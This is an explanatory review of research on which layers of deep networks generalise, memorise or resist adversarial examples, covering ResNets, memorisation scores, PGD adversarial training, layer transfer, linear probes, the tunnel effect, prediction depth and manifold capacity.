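# Generalisation, memorisation and adversarial robustness across the layers of deep networks

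## Layers, memorisation and adversarial examples

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object shown. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer before, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on the result. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. The aim is generalisation, which means producing correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training set. A network can also get training examples right by storing them, which is called memorisation. It can give a wrong output when someone has altered an input very slightly to fool it, which is a failure of adversarial robustness.

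Researchers have tried to find which layers of a deep network are responsible for generalisation, memorisation and adversarial robustness. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence for the common view that early layers generalise and late layers memorise, partly because researchers use the same terms for different measurements.

### Layers, stages and depth

In the notation of *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), layer l computes

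z_l = F_l(z_{l−1}; θ_l)

where θ_l stands for the layer's weights and z_l is its activation, the list of numbers that the layer outputs for one particular input. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Some experiments on location read the activations, often with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to one layer's activations to see what information they hold. Others interfere with the weights, for example by rewinding a layer, which means setting it back to its weights from earlier in training.

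Many of these experiments use a ResNet, an image classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. He and colleagues wanted to train networks with many layers, but a plain 56-layer network fitted its training data worse than a 20-layer one, even though the extra layers could in principle have copied their input through unchanged. They therefore added the input x of each small block of layers to the block's output F(x), giving F(x) + x, so that the layers in a block only have to output zero to pass x through unchanged.

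*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a ResNet as an input layer or two, four stages and an output layer. A stage is a group of consecutive layers that work at the same resolution, which halves from one stage to the next. Published results often treat a whole stage as one unit, so a finding about "layer 4" of a ResNet, meaning its last stage, may concern nine layers or only four, depending on the version.

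Layer position is how near a layer is to the input (early) or to the output (late). Depth is the total number of layers, so a claim about depth compares whole networks rather than layers within one network. ResNet-18 has a depth of 18: one convolution at the input, sixteen in the four stages, and the final classifier. Its sixteenth layer is late, whereas the sixteenth layer of ResNet-152 is early. He et al. trained a 1,202-layer network that made more errors on test images than their 110-layer one (7.93% against 6.43%), though both fitted the training data about equally well. They attributed the difference to overfitting, but a result about depth does not show which of the 1,202 layers were responsible. Despite its name, an example's "prediction depth" is a layer position, namely the layer from which probes already give the network's final answer.

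### What counts as memorisation

Memorisation has no agreed definition. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven definitions and complain that many papers use the word for any learning. The work on layers relies mainly on three: fitting wrong labels, a leave-one-out score, and verbatim recitation.

If a label is random, no pattern in the data predicts it, so a network that gets it right must have memorised it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as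 guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% and 85.75%, also without regularisation (constraints meant to reduce overfitting). On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and about 90% even with regularisation. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

Classical theory explains good generalisation by limits on what a model can fit, so it could not easily account for this result. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is essentially a model's ability to fit random labels. These networks score close to the maximum, at which the theory guarantees nothing about generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that training error is low for both real and random labels while test error is low only for real ones.

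The experiment raised the question of where in a network memorisation happens, though it did not examine individual layers. The network that generalises and the network that memorises have the same size, architecture and training procedure, so the difference must lie in their learned weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were wrong. These networks fitted every label and still classified new images better than chance, with accuracy falling steadily as the noise increased. The same set of weights therefore held both generalisable features and memorised exceptions. The two may be stored in different layers. In *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, Harutyunyan (2023) cites several studies which found that networks trained on noisy labels still learn useful features, especially in the early layers.

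Later work has shown that a network trained on random labels does more than store each example separately. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training aligns the weights with the main directions of variation in the images, which can speed up later training on real labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they disagreed strongly while each became more confident. The examples still affected one another. As the training set grew, the network needed fewer passes over each example to memorise it, even when the images were random pixels. Attri and Guth do not know why, but their result makes it less likely that each memorised example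 is stored in its own part of the network.

**The leave-one-out score.** Real datasets have few labels that are known to be wrong, so researchers also need a measure for ordinary examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this one for example i, with image x_i and label y_i:

mem(i) = Pr[network predicts y_i for x_i, when i is in the training set] − Pr[the same, when i is left out]

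The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a bee scores near 0, because the network can classify it correctly after training on the other bees. A picture scores near 1 if the network classifies it correctly only after training on it. With random labels and ten classes, an example scores about 0.9, because the network predicts its label almost always when the example is in the training set and about one time in ten when it is not.

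Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes). For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. They did the same for ImageNet with 2,000 networks. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Some of these had wrong labels, but many were correctly labelled and unusual. Removing the high-scoring examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples. A rare training image can be the only one that helps with a similar rare test image, so a method that suppresses all memorisation may also lower accuracy on new data.

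Feldman and Zhang also ran an early test of where memorisation occurs in a network. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything but the last layer fixed, and retrained only that layer on the 70% subsets. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed layers had already been trained on every example, so leaving one out of the last layer's training hardly mattered. Most of the memorisation was therefore present before the last layer, but the test does not show which of the earlier layers held it.

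**Verbatim recitation.** For large language models, even the subset method takes too much computation. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, count a string as memorised if the model, given the words that precede it in the training data, continues with exactly that string. In their example, a model given "My phone number is" completes it with the number from its training data. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of a 304-page Harry Potter novel from one short prompt.

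Reproducing a short string is less clear evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model never saw, which serves as the "left out" term in the leave-one-out score. On Wikipedia passages, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token continuations (a token is a word or part of one) about 24% as often as ones from its training data, so predictability explained roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length.

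### Where the weights sit

Weight counts matter when judging the claim that late layers memorise. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 adapts the ImageNet design to small images by shrinking the first convolution from 7×7 to 3×3 and removing the first pooling layer, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes. Each stage has four 3×3 convolutions, each with 9 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights. The number of output channels doubles whenever the resolution halves, a rule that He and colleagues chose to keep the computing time per layer constant. Doubling both channel counts quadruples the weights.

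| Stage | Image size | Filters per layer | Convolution weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 64 | 147,456 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 16×16 | 128 | 524,288 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8×8 | 256 | 2,097,152 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 4×4 | 512 | 8,388,608 | 75.2% |

The counts include the 1×1 convolutions on the shortcuts between stages. The last two stages hold about 94% of the weights. If memorised information were spread evenly over the weights, nearly all of it would be in these stages, so a finding that late layers memorise would partly reflect where the weights are. The imbalance also affects experiments that alter the weights, since resetting stage 4 disturbs 57 times as many as resetting stage 1. The CIFAR-10 networks of He and colleagues are much smaller and have three stages, but the same rule puts about three quarters of their weights in the last stage.

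However, the number of weights in stage 1 does not by itself rule out storing the whole training set there. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, fewer than stage 1 alone has. The proof concerns a purpose-built network, so it does not show that stage 1 could store the whole set.

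There is also some direct evidence against a simple link between a layer's size and how much it memorises. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied networks that learn from images without labels. They compared each layer's activations in a network that had trained on an image with those in a network that had not. In a small ResNet, their memorisation score rose from 0.091 at the first layer to 0.308 at the eighth. The score accumulates from layer to layer, so this rise does not show that memorisation happens mainly in late layers. Each layer added a similar amount, between 0.027 and 0.034, and the amount did not track the layer's number of weights. These networks had no labels to memorise, so the finding may not carry over to classifiers.

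### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network gets wrong, where x is an ordinary input and δ a change within a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is

||δ||∞ ≤ 8/255

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single number in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and all of these values may change by up to 8 at the same time. People can barely see the difference.

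The standard way to find such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute, for every value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss (its measure of error), and move each value one small step in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has left the budget, then repeat from step 2.

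Each step updates the image by x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y))), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, α is the step size and Π projects the image back into the allowed range. The attacker needs the weights θ because computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer, as in training, except that the attack changes the image instead of the weights.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of a defence. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

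min over θ of E[ max over ||δ||∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training, so in practice one generates new adversarial examples from each batch of images and then updates the weights on them. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which makes each update take roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

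PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. To see how close it comes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Using a weaker attack in the inner problem does not work at this budget. Networks trained against a single-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

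Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends on which attack is used. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy without adversarial training, 7.9 percentage points higher. Robust accuracy on test images can also fall when adversarial training continues too long, which is called robust overfitting.

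Mądry and colleagues found that robustness also needs a bigger network. Small networks trained adversarially predicted the same class for every image. For CIFAR-10, however, they made the layers ten times wider and kept the number of layers the same, so their result does not show whether extra depth would have helped.

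## How well features from each layer transfer to new tasks

One demanding test of whether a layer's features generalise is to reuse them for a task with different images and classes. Researchers train a network on a first task, copy its first n layers into a new network, give the remaining layers random weights and train the new network on a second task. They can either freeze the copied layers, keeping their weights fixed, or fine-tune them, training them further along with the rest. If the new network with frozen layers does as well as one trained on the second task from the start, the copied features are general enough for both tasks. Researchers repeat this for each n to find the layers at which features stop being general.

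### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how well features from each layer of an eight-layer convolutional network transfer to new tasks. Image networks nearly always learn first-layer filters that respond to edges and patches of colour, whatever the training images. The last layer has one output for each class of its own task, so features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

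To find out where, they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained a base network on each half. For every n from 1 to 7 they then built four further networks and trained them on B:

| Name | Source of the first n layers | Copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| AnB | base network for A | frozen |
| AnB+ | base network for A | fine-tuned |
| BnB | base network for B | frozen |
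| BnB+ | base network for B | fine-tuned |

The BnB network is the control. Its copied features come from the same task it is trained on, so specialisation to another task cannot explain any drop in performance below the base network.

The base network for B reached 62.5% accuracy. Copying one or two layers from A barely reduced this, copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. Increasing specialisation of the features cannot alone explain these drops, because the control networks also lost accuracy when three to six layers were copied, with the largest losses at four and five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the control networks' losses to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had learned features that work only in combination, and retraining the upper layers while the lower ones stayed frozen did not recover that combination. With six or seven layers copied,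 there was little left to relearn, and the control networks nearly regained the base accuracy.

The loss therefore had two causes. At layers 3 to 5 it came mostly from broken co-adaptation, and at layers 6 and 7 mostly from specialisation to the old task. An experiment that cuts a network in the middle without such a control will overstate how specialised the middle layers are. The measurements are fairly sparse because each network took nine and a half days to train.

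Fine-tuning removed the drop in accuracy. BnB+ networks matched the base network, and AnB+ networks beat it by 1.6 points on average, or 2.1 points with at least five layers copied. Longer training does not explain the gain, because BnB+ networks trained for just as long and did not improve on the base network. So even the late layers learned on A were a better starting point for B than random weights.

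How specialised a layer appears also depends on the second task. Random halves of ImageNet are similar. For example, each will contain about half of its 13 kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split the classes into 551 of man-made things and 449 of natural ones. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25 points on this split, compared with 8 on the random halves. Features from the dissimilar task still did better than random filters. Freezing three layers of random filters reduced accuracy almost to chance, although they suspect that other training settings would have helped.

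### Linear probes

Copying layers requires training a new network for every value of n. A linear probe is much cheaper. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the activation h_k of layer k and fit only

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax turns its outputs into a probability for each class. The network itself does not change. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the result does not depend on a lucky starting point.

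Probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet predicted the classes the network had learned. Their error on held-out images was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The error fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point.

A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer. Its accuracy can therefore rise with depth, even though no layer can add information about the image to what it receives. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains the same information as the picture, but a person reading it would not recognise the lion in time to escape.

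Early layers can output millions of numbers per image, enough for a probe to overfit its training labels, so researchers usually average each filter's responses over the whole image first. A good probe score does not prove that training created the features. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some researchers instead use k-nearest-neighbour probes, which classify an activation by the labels of the activations most similar to it.

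Researchers can also measure transfer by fitting the probe to the labels of a new dataset, and the results can differ sharply from those of copying layers. In the experiment of Yosinski and colleagues, the first layer transferred perfectly because seven trainable layers came after it. Such a layer scores poorly with a probe, since a linear classifier can do little with edges and colours. Copying tests whether a layer has kept the information a new task needs, while probing also tests whether a linear classifier can use that information directly. This is one reason why early layers tend to do better in copying experiments and middle or late layers in probing experiments.

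### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, used probes to study networks that are large for their task. They trained a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolutions), VGG-19 (a convolutional network with 19 layers and no shortcuts) and ResNet-34 on small images. Probe accuracy on the original task rose over the early layers and then levelled off. They called the layers where accuracy rose the extractor and the rest the tunnel, and set the boundary where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the boundary fell at layer 4 of 13 in the perceptron, layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 and layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34.

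The tunnel layers compress their input. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this by the numerical rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. They calculated the rank by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the perceptron and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. In VGG-19, the activations for images of the same class also moved closer together, and those for different classes moved apart.

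A new task may need the differences that this compression removes. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose through the extractor, then fell along with the rank through the tunnel. In most of their experiments, the last layer before the tunnel was the best one for new data.

The tunnel began at layer 4 in perceptrons of every depth tested, so adding layers only made it longer. ResNet-34 began its tunnel at layer 20 when trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but at layer 29 when trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The same layer position can therefore belong to the extractor for one task and to the tunnel for another. Training VGG-19 on more images with the same number of classes made little difference to where its tunnel began.

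All of these networks had learned from images of 32×32 pixels with at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is universal, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They defined its strength by accuracy on new datasets:

r = 100 × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

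A network without a tunnel scores 100. Of the 64 networks, 39 scored below 80, which they call a strong tunnel, and four had practically none. They then compared networks that differed in one training or design choice:

| Change | Average r before | Average r after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random cropping and flipping of training images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Remove two early pooling steps from a VGG network | 64.9 | 84.4 |
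| Increase a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2 | 69.4 |

The number of classes had the largest influence on r in a joint analysis of all the variables. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, spreading them over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, whereas adding more images per class had little effect. Higher image resolution also weakened it. Harun and colleagues found the variety of the training data more important than having too many weights for the task, which Masarczyk and colleagues had blamed for the tunnel.

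They also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. They therefore revised the hypothesis to propose that the tunnel begins later as the training data becomes more diverse, and that with enough diversity there is no tunnel. Late layers transfer poorly in networks trained on CIFAR-10, but this may not be true of networks trained on larger datasets.

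The two groups disagree about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they replaced the tunnel in the network saved after the first task with the tunnel from after the second, accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%, so the tunnels seemed interchangeable. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. The same swap lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. Tunnels may therefore be interchangeable only when the tasks are easy and have few classes.

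### Intermediate and final layers in current models

Many people now use large pretrained models as fixed feature extractors, usually taking the output of the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the last layer is the best choice for language models by using each layer's activations as features for 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

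Skean and colleagues then probed five vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In four of them, accuracy rose until the last layer. The exception was AIM, which had learned by predicting the next patch of an image, as many language models learn by predicting the next word. The researchers concluded that this autoregressive training makes middle layers better than late ones.

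Their own language results show that this explanation is incomplete, since middle layers also did better in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words and is not autoregressive. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) also points out that Skean and colleagues tested the vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of those models' training data. The last layer may have done best because the test images resembled the training images.

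Odonnat and colleagues took a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed every layer on 11 other datasets. The last layers did well on flowers and ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast or added noise, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. When they fine-tuned the model on each dataset and probed it again, accuracy rose towards the last layer every time. Because the architecture and the test were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the mismatch between training data and new data, known as distribution shift, affects which layers transfer best. Their ranking of the datasets by shift is less certain, because they used accuracy after fine-tuning as a stand-in for shift, and noisy images may also be harder for any network to classify.

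In November 2026, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues extended the work in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* to 15 vision models with up to 7 billion weights, 18 image datasets and nine language models. They also probed eight places inside each layer, whereas the usual practice is to probe only the layer's final output. A transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different patches or words, and a feedforward part, which expands each activation into a longer list of numbers and then shrinks it again.

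For the same 86-million-weight model, the advantage of the best place over the last layer's output varied widely between datasets:

| Test images | Last layer's output | Best place in any layer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 92.2% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced contrast | 82.2% | 84.2% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 68.9% | 76.2% | 7.3 |
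| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 60.1% | 70.6% | 10.5 |

Across all 15 models, the gain was larger on datasets that were harder for the usual probe (a rank correlation of 0.87). In a separate test, Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best layer moved towards the input. Models trained on more data gained less. The autoregressive family, AIMv2, gained less than two of the three other families, which is further evidence against autoregressive training as the main cause. Odonnat and colleagues caution that the families differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training data.

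These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place to take features from by its accuracy on the test images. Layer position accounts for only part of each gain, since choosing the best layer but still using its usual output recovered 32% of the possible gain for vision models and 39% for language models. In vision models, the best place was most often inside the feedforward part of the last layer, where the activation has the most dimensions. The number of dimensions alone does not explain this, because in the models they checked, an activation of the same size one step earlier did worse than the layer's usual output.

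In the language models, features from the best place in the network scored 2.0 to 4.1 points higher than features from the last layer. The usual output of a layer 60% of the way through scored at most 1.3 points higher, and in the smallest Llama model it scored 1.1 points lower. These differences are much smaller than those Skean and colleagues reported, though the models were different and the tasks were all classification. Features from the normalisation step just before that layer's feedforward part scored 2.0 to 3.5 points higher than the last layer. Middle layers of language models hold better features for many new tasks, but comparing only layer outputs misses most of the available improvement.

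### Specialisation without memorisation

A layer can be specialised to its task without having memorised any example, so poor transfer from late layers does not show that they memorise. For instance, a feature that distinguishes dog breeds may work on every new photograph of a dog, even though it is useless for classifying aircraft.

In a 17-layer VGG trained by Harun and colleagues, probe accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9. Accuracy on unseen test images from the original dataset did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. Between these layers, the features became more useful for classifying unseen images of the original classes and less useful for other classes. Memorising the training examples would not have improved accuracy on unseen images.

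Yosinski and colleagues concluded that their network overfitted little, because increasing the training set from 1,000 to 1,300 images per class raised its accuracy on held-out images only from 54.1% to 55.2%. The network may still have memorised some unusual images, but this is unlikely to explain a loss of 25 points when features are transferred between man-made and natural classes.

The compression in the tunnel is also different from memorising training examples. A layer that gives nearly the same activation for every picture of a truck has discarded the details that distinguish one truck from another, which a new task may need. These transfer experiments could not detect memorisation because they used neither wrong labels nor networks trained without a given example.

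## Signs of memorisation in the activations of each layer

Researchers look for signs of memorisation by training a network until it fits random labels and then examining the activations of each layer. If a layer places images with the same random label close together, the network must have learned that grouping from the labels. Several studies since 2018 have found such groupings almost entirely in the last few layers. These studies provide much of the support for the view that late layers memorise.

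### Nearest neighbours at each layer

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier works purely by memorisation. It stores every training example and classifies a new input by a vote among the k most similar examples. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) therefore compared deep networks with it in *DNN or k-NN*. They trained a Wide-ResNet, which has more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), once with the true labels and once with random ones. They then fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 30 and two linear classifiers at each layer of the trained networks.

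With true labels, accuracy on test images improved gradually from layer to layer. With random labels, the classifiers could reproduce the training labels only from the last layers, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that memorisation happens only there.

Memorisation may begin earlier than the nearest-neighbour test detects it. With ten classes and random labels, the 30 nearest neighbours of an image in an untrained layer include about three with each label, so their vote gives almost no information about the image's label. The vote becomes reliable only once the network has placed many unrelated images with the same label near that image. A layer that has partly grouped images by label could therefore produce much the same result as one that has not grouped them at all.

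Cohen and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier just before the last layer with the network's own output. In deep networks trained on true labels, the two gave the same answer for almost every test image. In networks trained on random labels, the difference between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities was similar on training and test images until the network fitted every training label. The difference then shrank towards zero on the training images and grew on the test images. A similar split appeared when networks overfitted true labels because they were trained on fewer images without regularisation. The researchers suggest using this split as a warning sign of overfitting.

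### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), applied nearest-neighbour probes to individual images. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which the probe, along with every later probe, matches the network's final answer. In ResNet-18 it can range from 0 (the raw input) to 10 (the output probabilities).

Here is the calculation for two invented training images, both of cats. The network has fitted both labels, including the wrong one.

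| Probe at layer | Typical cat, labelled "cat" | Cat, wrongly labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog |
| 4 to 8 | cat | cat |
| 9 and 10 | cat | dog |
| Network's final answer | cat | dog |
| **Prediction depth** | **0** | **9** |

The prediction of the probe at layer 3 matches the final answer for the mislabelled cat, but this does not count because the next probe's prediction differs again.

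Real images followed this pattern. Training images with a prediction depth of 0 were typical members of their class, while those with the greatest depth were mislabelled or visually confusing. The average was lowest for the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and highest for CIFAR-100, which matches how hard the datasets seem to people. Baldock and colleagues related prediction depth to three other measures of difficulty:

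- **Agreement between networks.** They trained 250 networks on random 90% subsets of the data and tested each on the remaining images. Held-out images with a low prediction depth got the same answer from nearly all of the networks, though not always the correct one. For images with a high prediction depth, the answer often depended on the training subset and the random starting weights.
- **Time to learn.** In VGG-16, prediction depth correlated with the training step after which the network's answer stopped changing. The correlation ranged from 0.70 on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100.
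- **Distance from error.** On CIFAR-10, images with a higher prediction depth needed a smaller change to flip the answer (a correlation of −0.69). Baldock and colleagues estimated this change with a linear approximation and did not run an attack, so the link to adversarial robustness is only suggestive.

They then gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG-16 on them. In the early and middle layers, the probes tended to assign the mislabelled images to their original classes. In the last layers, the probes' accuracy fell on the original labels and rose on the new ones. The network's own predictions shifted in the same way during training. It first classified many of the mislabelled images correctly and later predicted their new labels.

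A high prediction depth does not by itself mean that the network has memorised an image, because held-out images can have one too. Baldock and colleagues therefore compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was not:

| | Low depth in training | High depth in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when held out** | Easy | Looks like a different class |
| **High depth when held out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ambiguous |

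Among the birds in CIFAR-10, small garden birds were easy, birds against a blue sky looked like aeroplanes, and ostriches were ambiguous unless the network had trained on their labels. Mislabelled images are in the same group as images that look like a different class. When such an image is held out, the network's prediction settles in early layers on the class that the picture shows. When the image is in the training set, the network learns to replace that class with the given label, and the probes show the change only in late layers. Comparing the two cases comes closest to the leave-one-out score, since it isolates the effect of training on the image itself.

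For the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their labels, replacing the network's answer with the layer 4 probe's answer raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. Much of this gain comes from how Baldock and colleagues chose the images. A low depth in training means that early probes already agree with the correct label, and identifying such images requires training on their labels.

Prediction depth also depends on the training method. When Baldock and colleagues trained a network with very small steps and a loss that does not reward confident answers, it did not group even its training images by class until the last layers. They do not claim that lowering prediction depth is enough for good accuracy, or expect freezing the later layers to produce good generalisation.

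### The shape of each class

Nearest neighbours show whether images with the same label lie close together, but not how hard it is to separate one class from the others. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured this difficulty with a method from statistical physics in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They treated the activations of all images in one class, at one layer, as a cloud of points called a manifold. In their experiments, the cloud for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes had 50 points.

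The main measure is manifold capacity. Suppose someone divides the classes at random into two groups, and a linear classifier has to put every point of one group on one side of a flat boundary and every point of the other group on the other side. With enough dimensions this is nearly always possible, and with too few it is nearly always impossible. Capacity is

α = P / N

where P is the number of classes and N is the number of dimensions at which about half of all such divisions are possible. A higher capacity means that the classes are easier to separate.

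If the 50 points in each of the 100 classes have nothing in common, the classifier has to separate 100 × 50 = 5,000 unrelated points. Thomas Cover showed that a linear classifier has a 50% chance of separating a random two-way split of unrelated points when there are two points per dimension. The 5,000 points therefore need 2,500 dimensions, and the capacity is 100/2,500 = 0.04. A layer that has learned nothing about a set of labels will have a capacity close to this minimum.

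Capacity depends mainly on two properties of the clouds. The radius R is the size of a cloud as the boundary meets it, and the dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the points nearest the boundary spread out. When the clouds lie in random positions, the relation is approximately

1/α = ∫ from −∞ to R√D of [(R√D − t)² / (R² + 1)] φ(t) dt

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, then R = 0 and α = 2, which is Cover's two points per dimension. Larger or higher-dimensional clouds lower the capacity. So does correlation between the positions of their centres, which Stephenson and colleagues measured separately.

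They gave half of the training images random labels and trained VGG-16 for up to 1,000 passes over the data (epochs), without weight decay or other regularisation, until it fitted nearly every label. They then calculated the capacity of each layer for four sets of examples:

| Set | Images | Label during training | Label used to form the clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Half of the training images | Correct | Correct |
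| Permuted | The other half | Random | Random |
| Restored | The same images as the permuted set | Random | Correct |
| Test | New images | None | Correct |

The permuted and restored sets contain the same activations and differ only in how the researchers group them. High capacity for the permuted set is a sign of memorisation, while high capacity for the restored set means the layer still represents what the images show.

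At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the capacity of the permuted set stayed near the minimum of 0.04 in every layer, while that of the other three sets rose towards the output. The network was therefore grouping the mislabelled images by their correct classes, although it had been trained throughout on their random labels.

By the end of training, this had changed abruptly in about the last two convolutional layers and the layers after them. In these layers, the capacity of the permuted set rose sharply while its radius and dimension fell, and the capacity of the restored set dropped below its earlier level. In the earlier layers, all four sets looked about the same as they had at the best epoch. Stephenson and colleagues had expected a gradual change from layer to layer, as earlier work had suggested.

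Other networks showed the same pattern less clearly. In ResNet-18, the change appeared in the last two measured layers on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet on which the network memorised only part of the random labels. In AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, the change was smaller and appeared in the last three layers. The CIFAR-100 results held over a wide range of label noise levels.

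### From activations to weights

Measuring activations cannot show which weights cause memorisation. The activation at layer l depends on the weights of every layer up to l, so a grouping that becomes visible at layer 16 may depend on small differences between images that weights in much earlier layers preserved or amplified. Capacity and nearest-neighbour votes would not detect those differences until they were large enough to change how whole classes are arranged.

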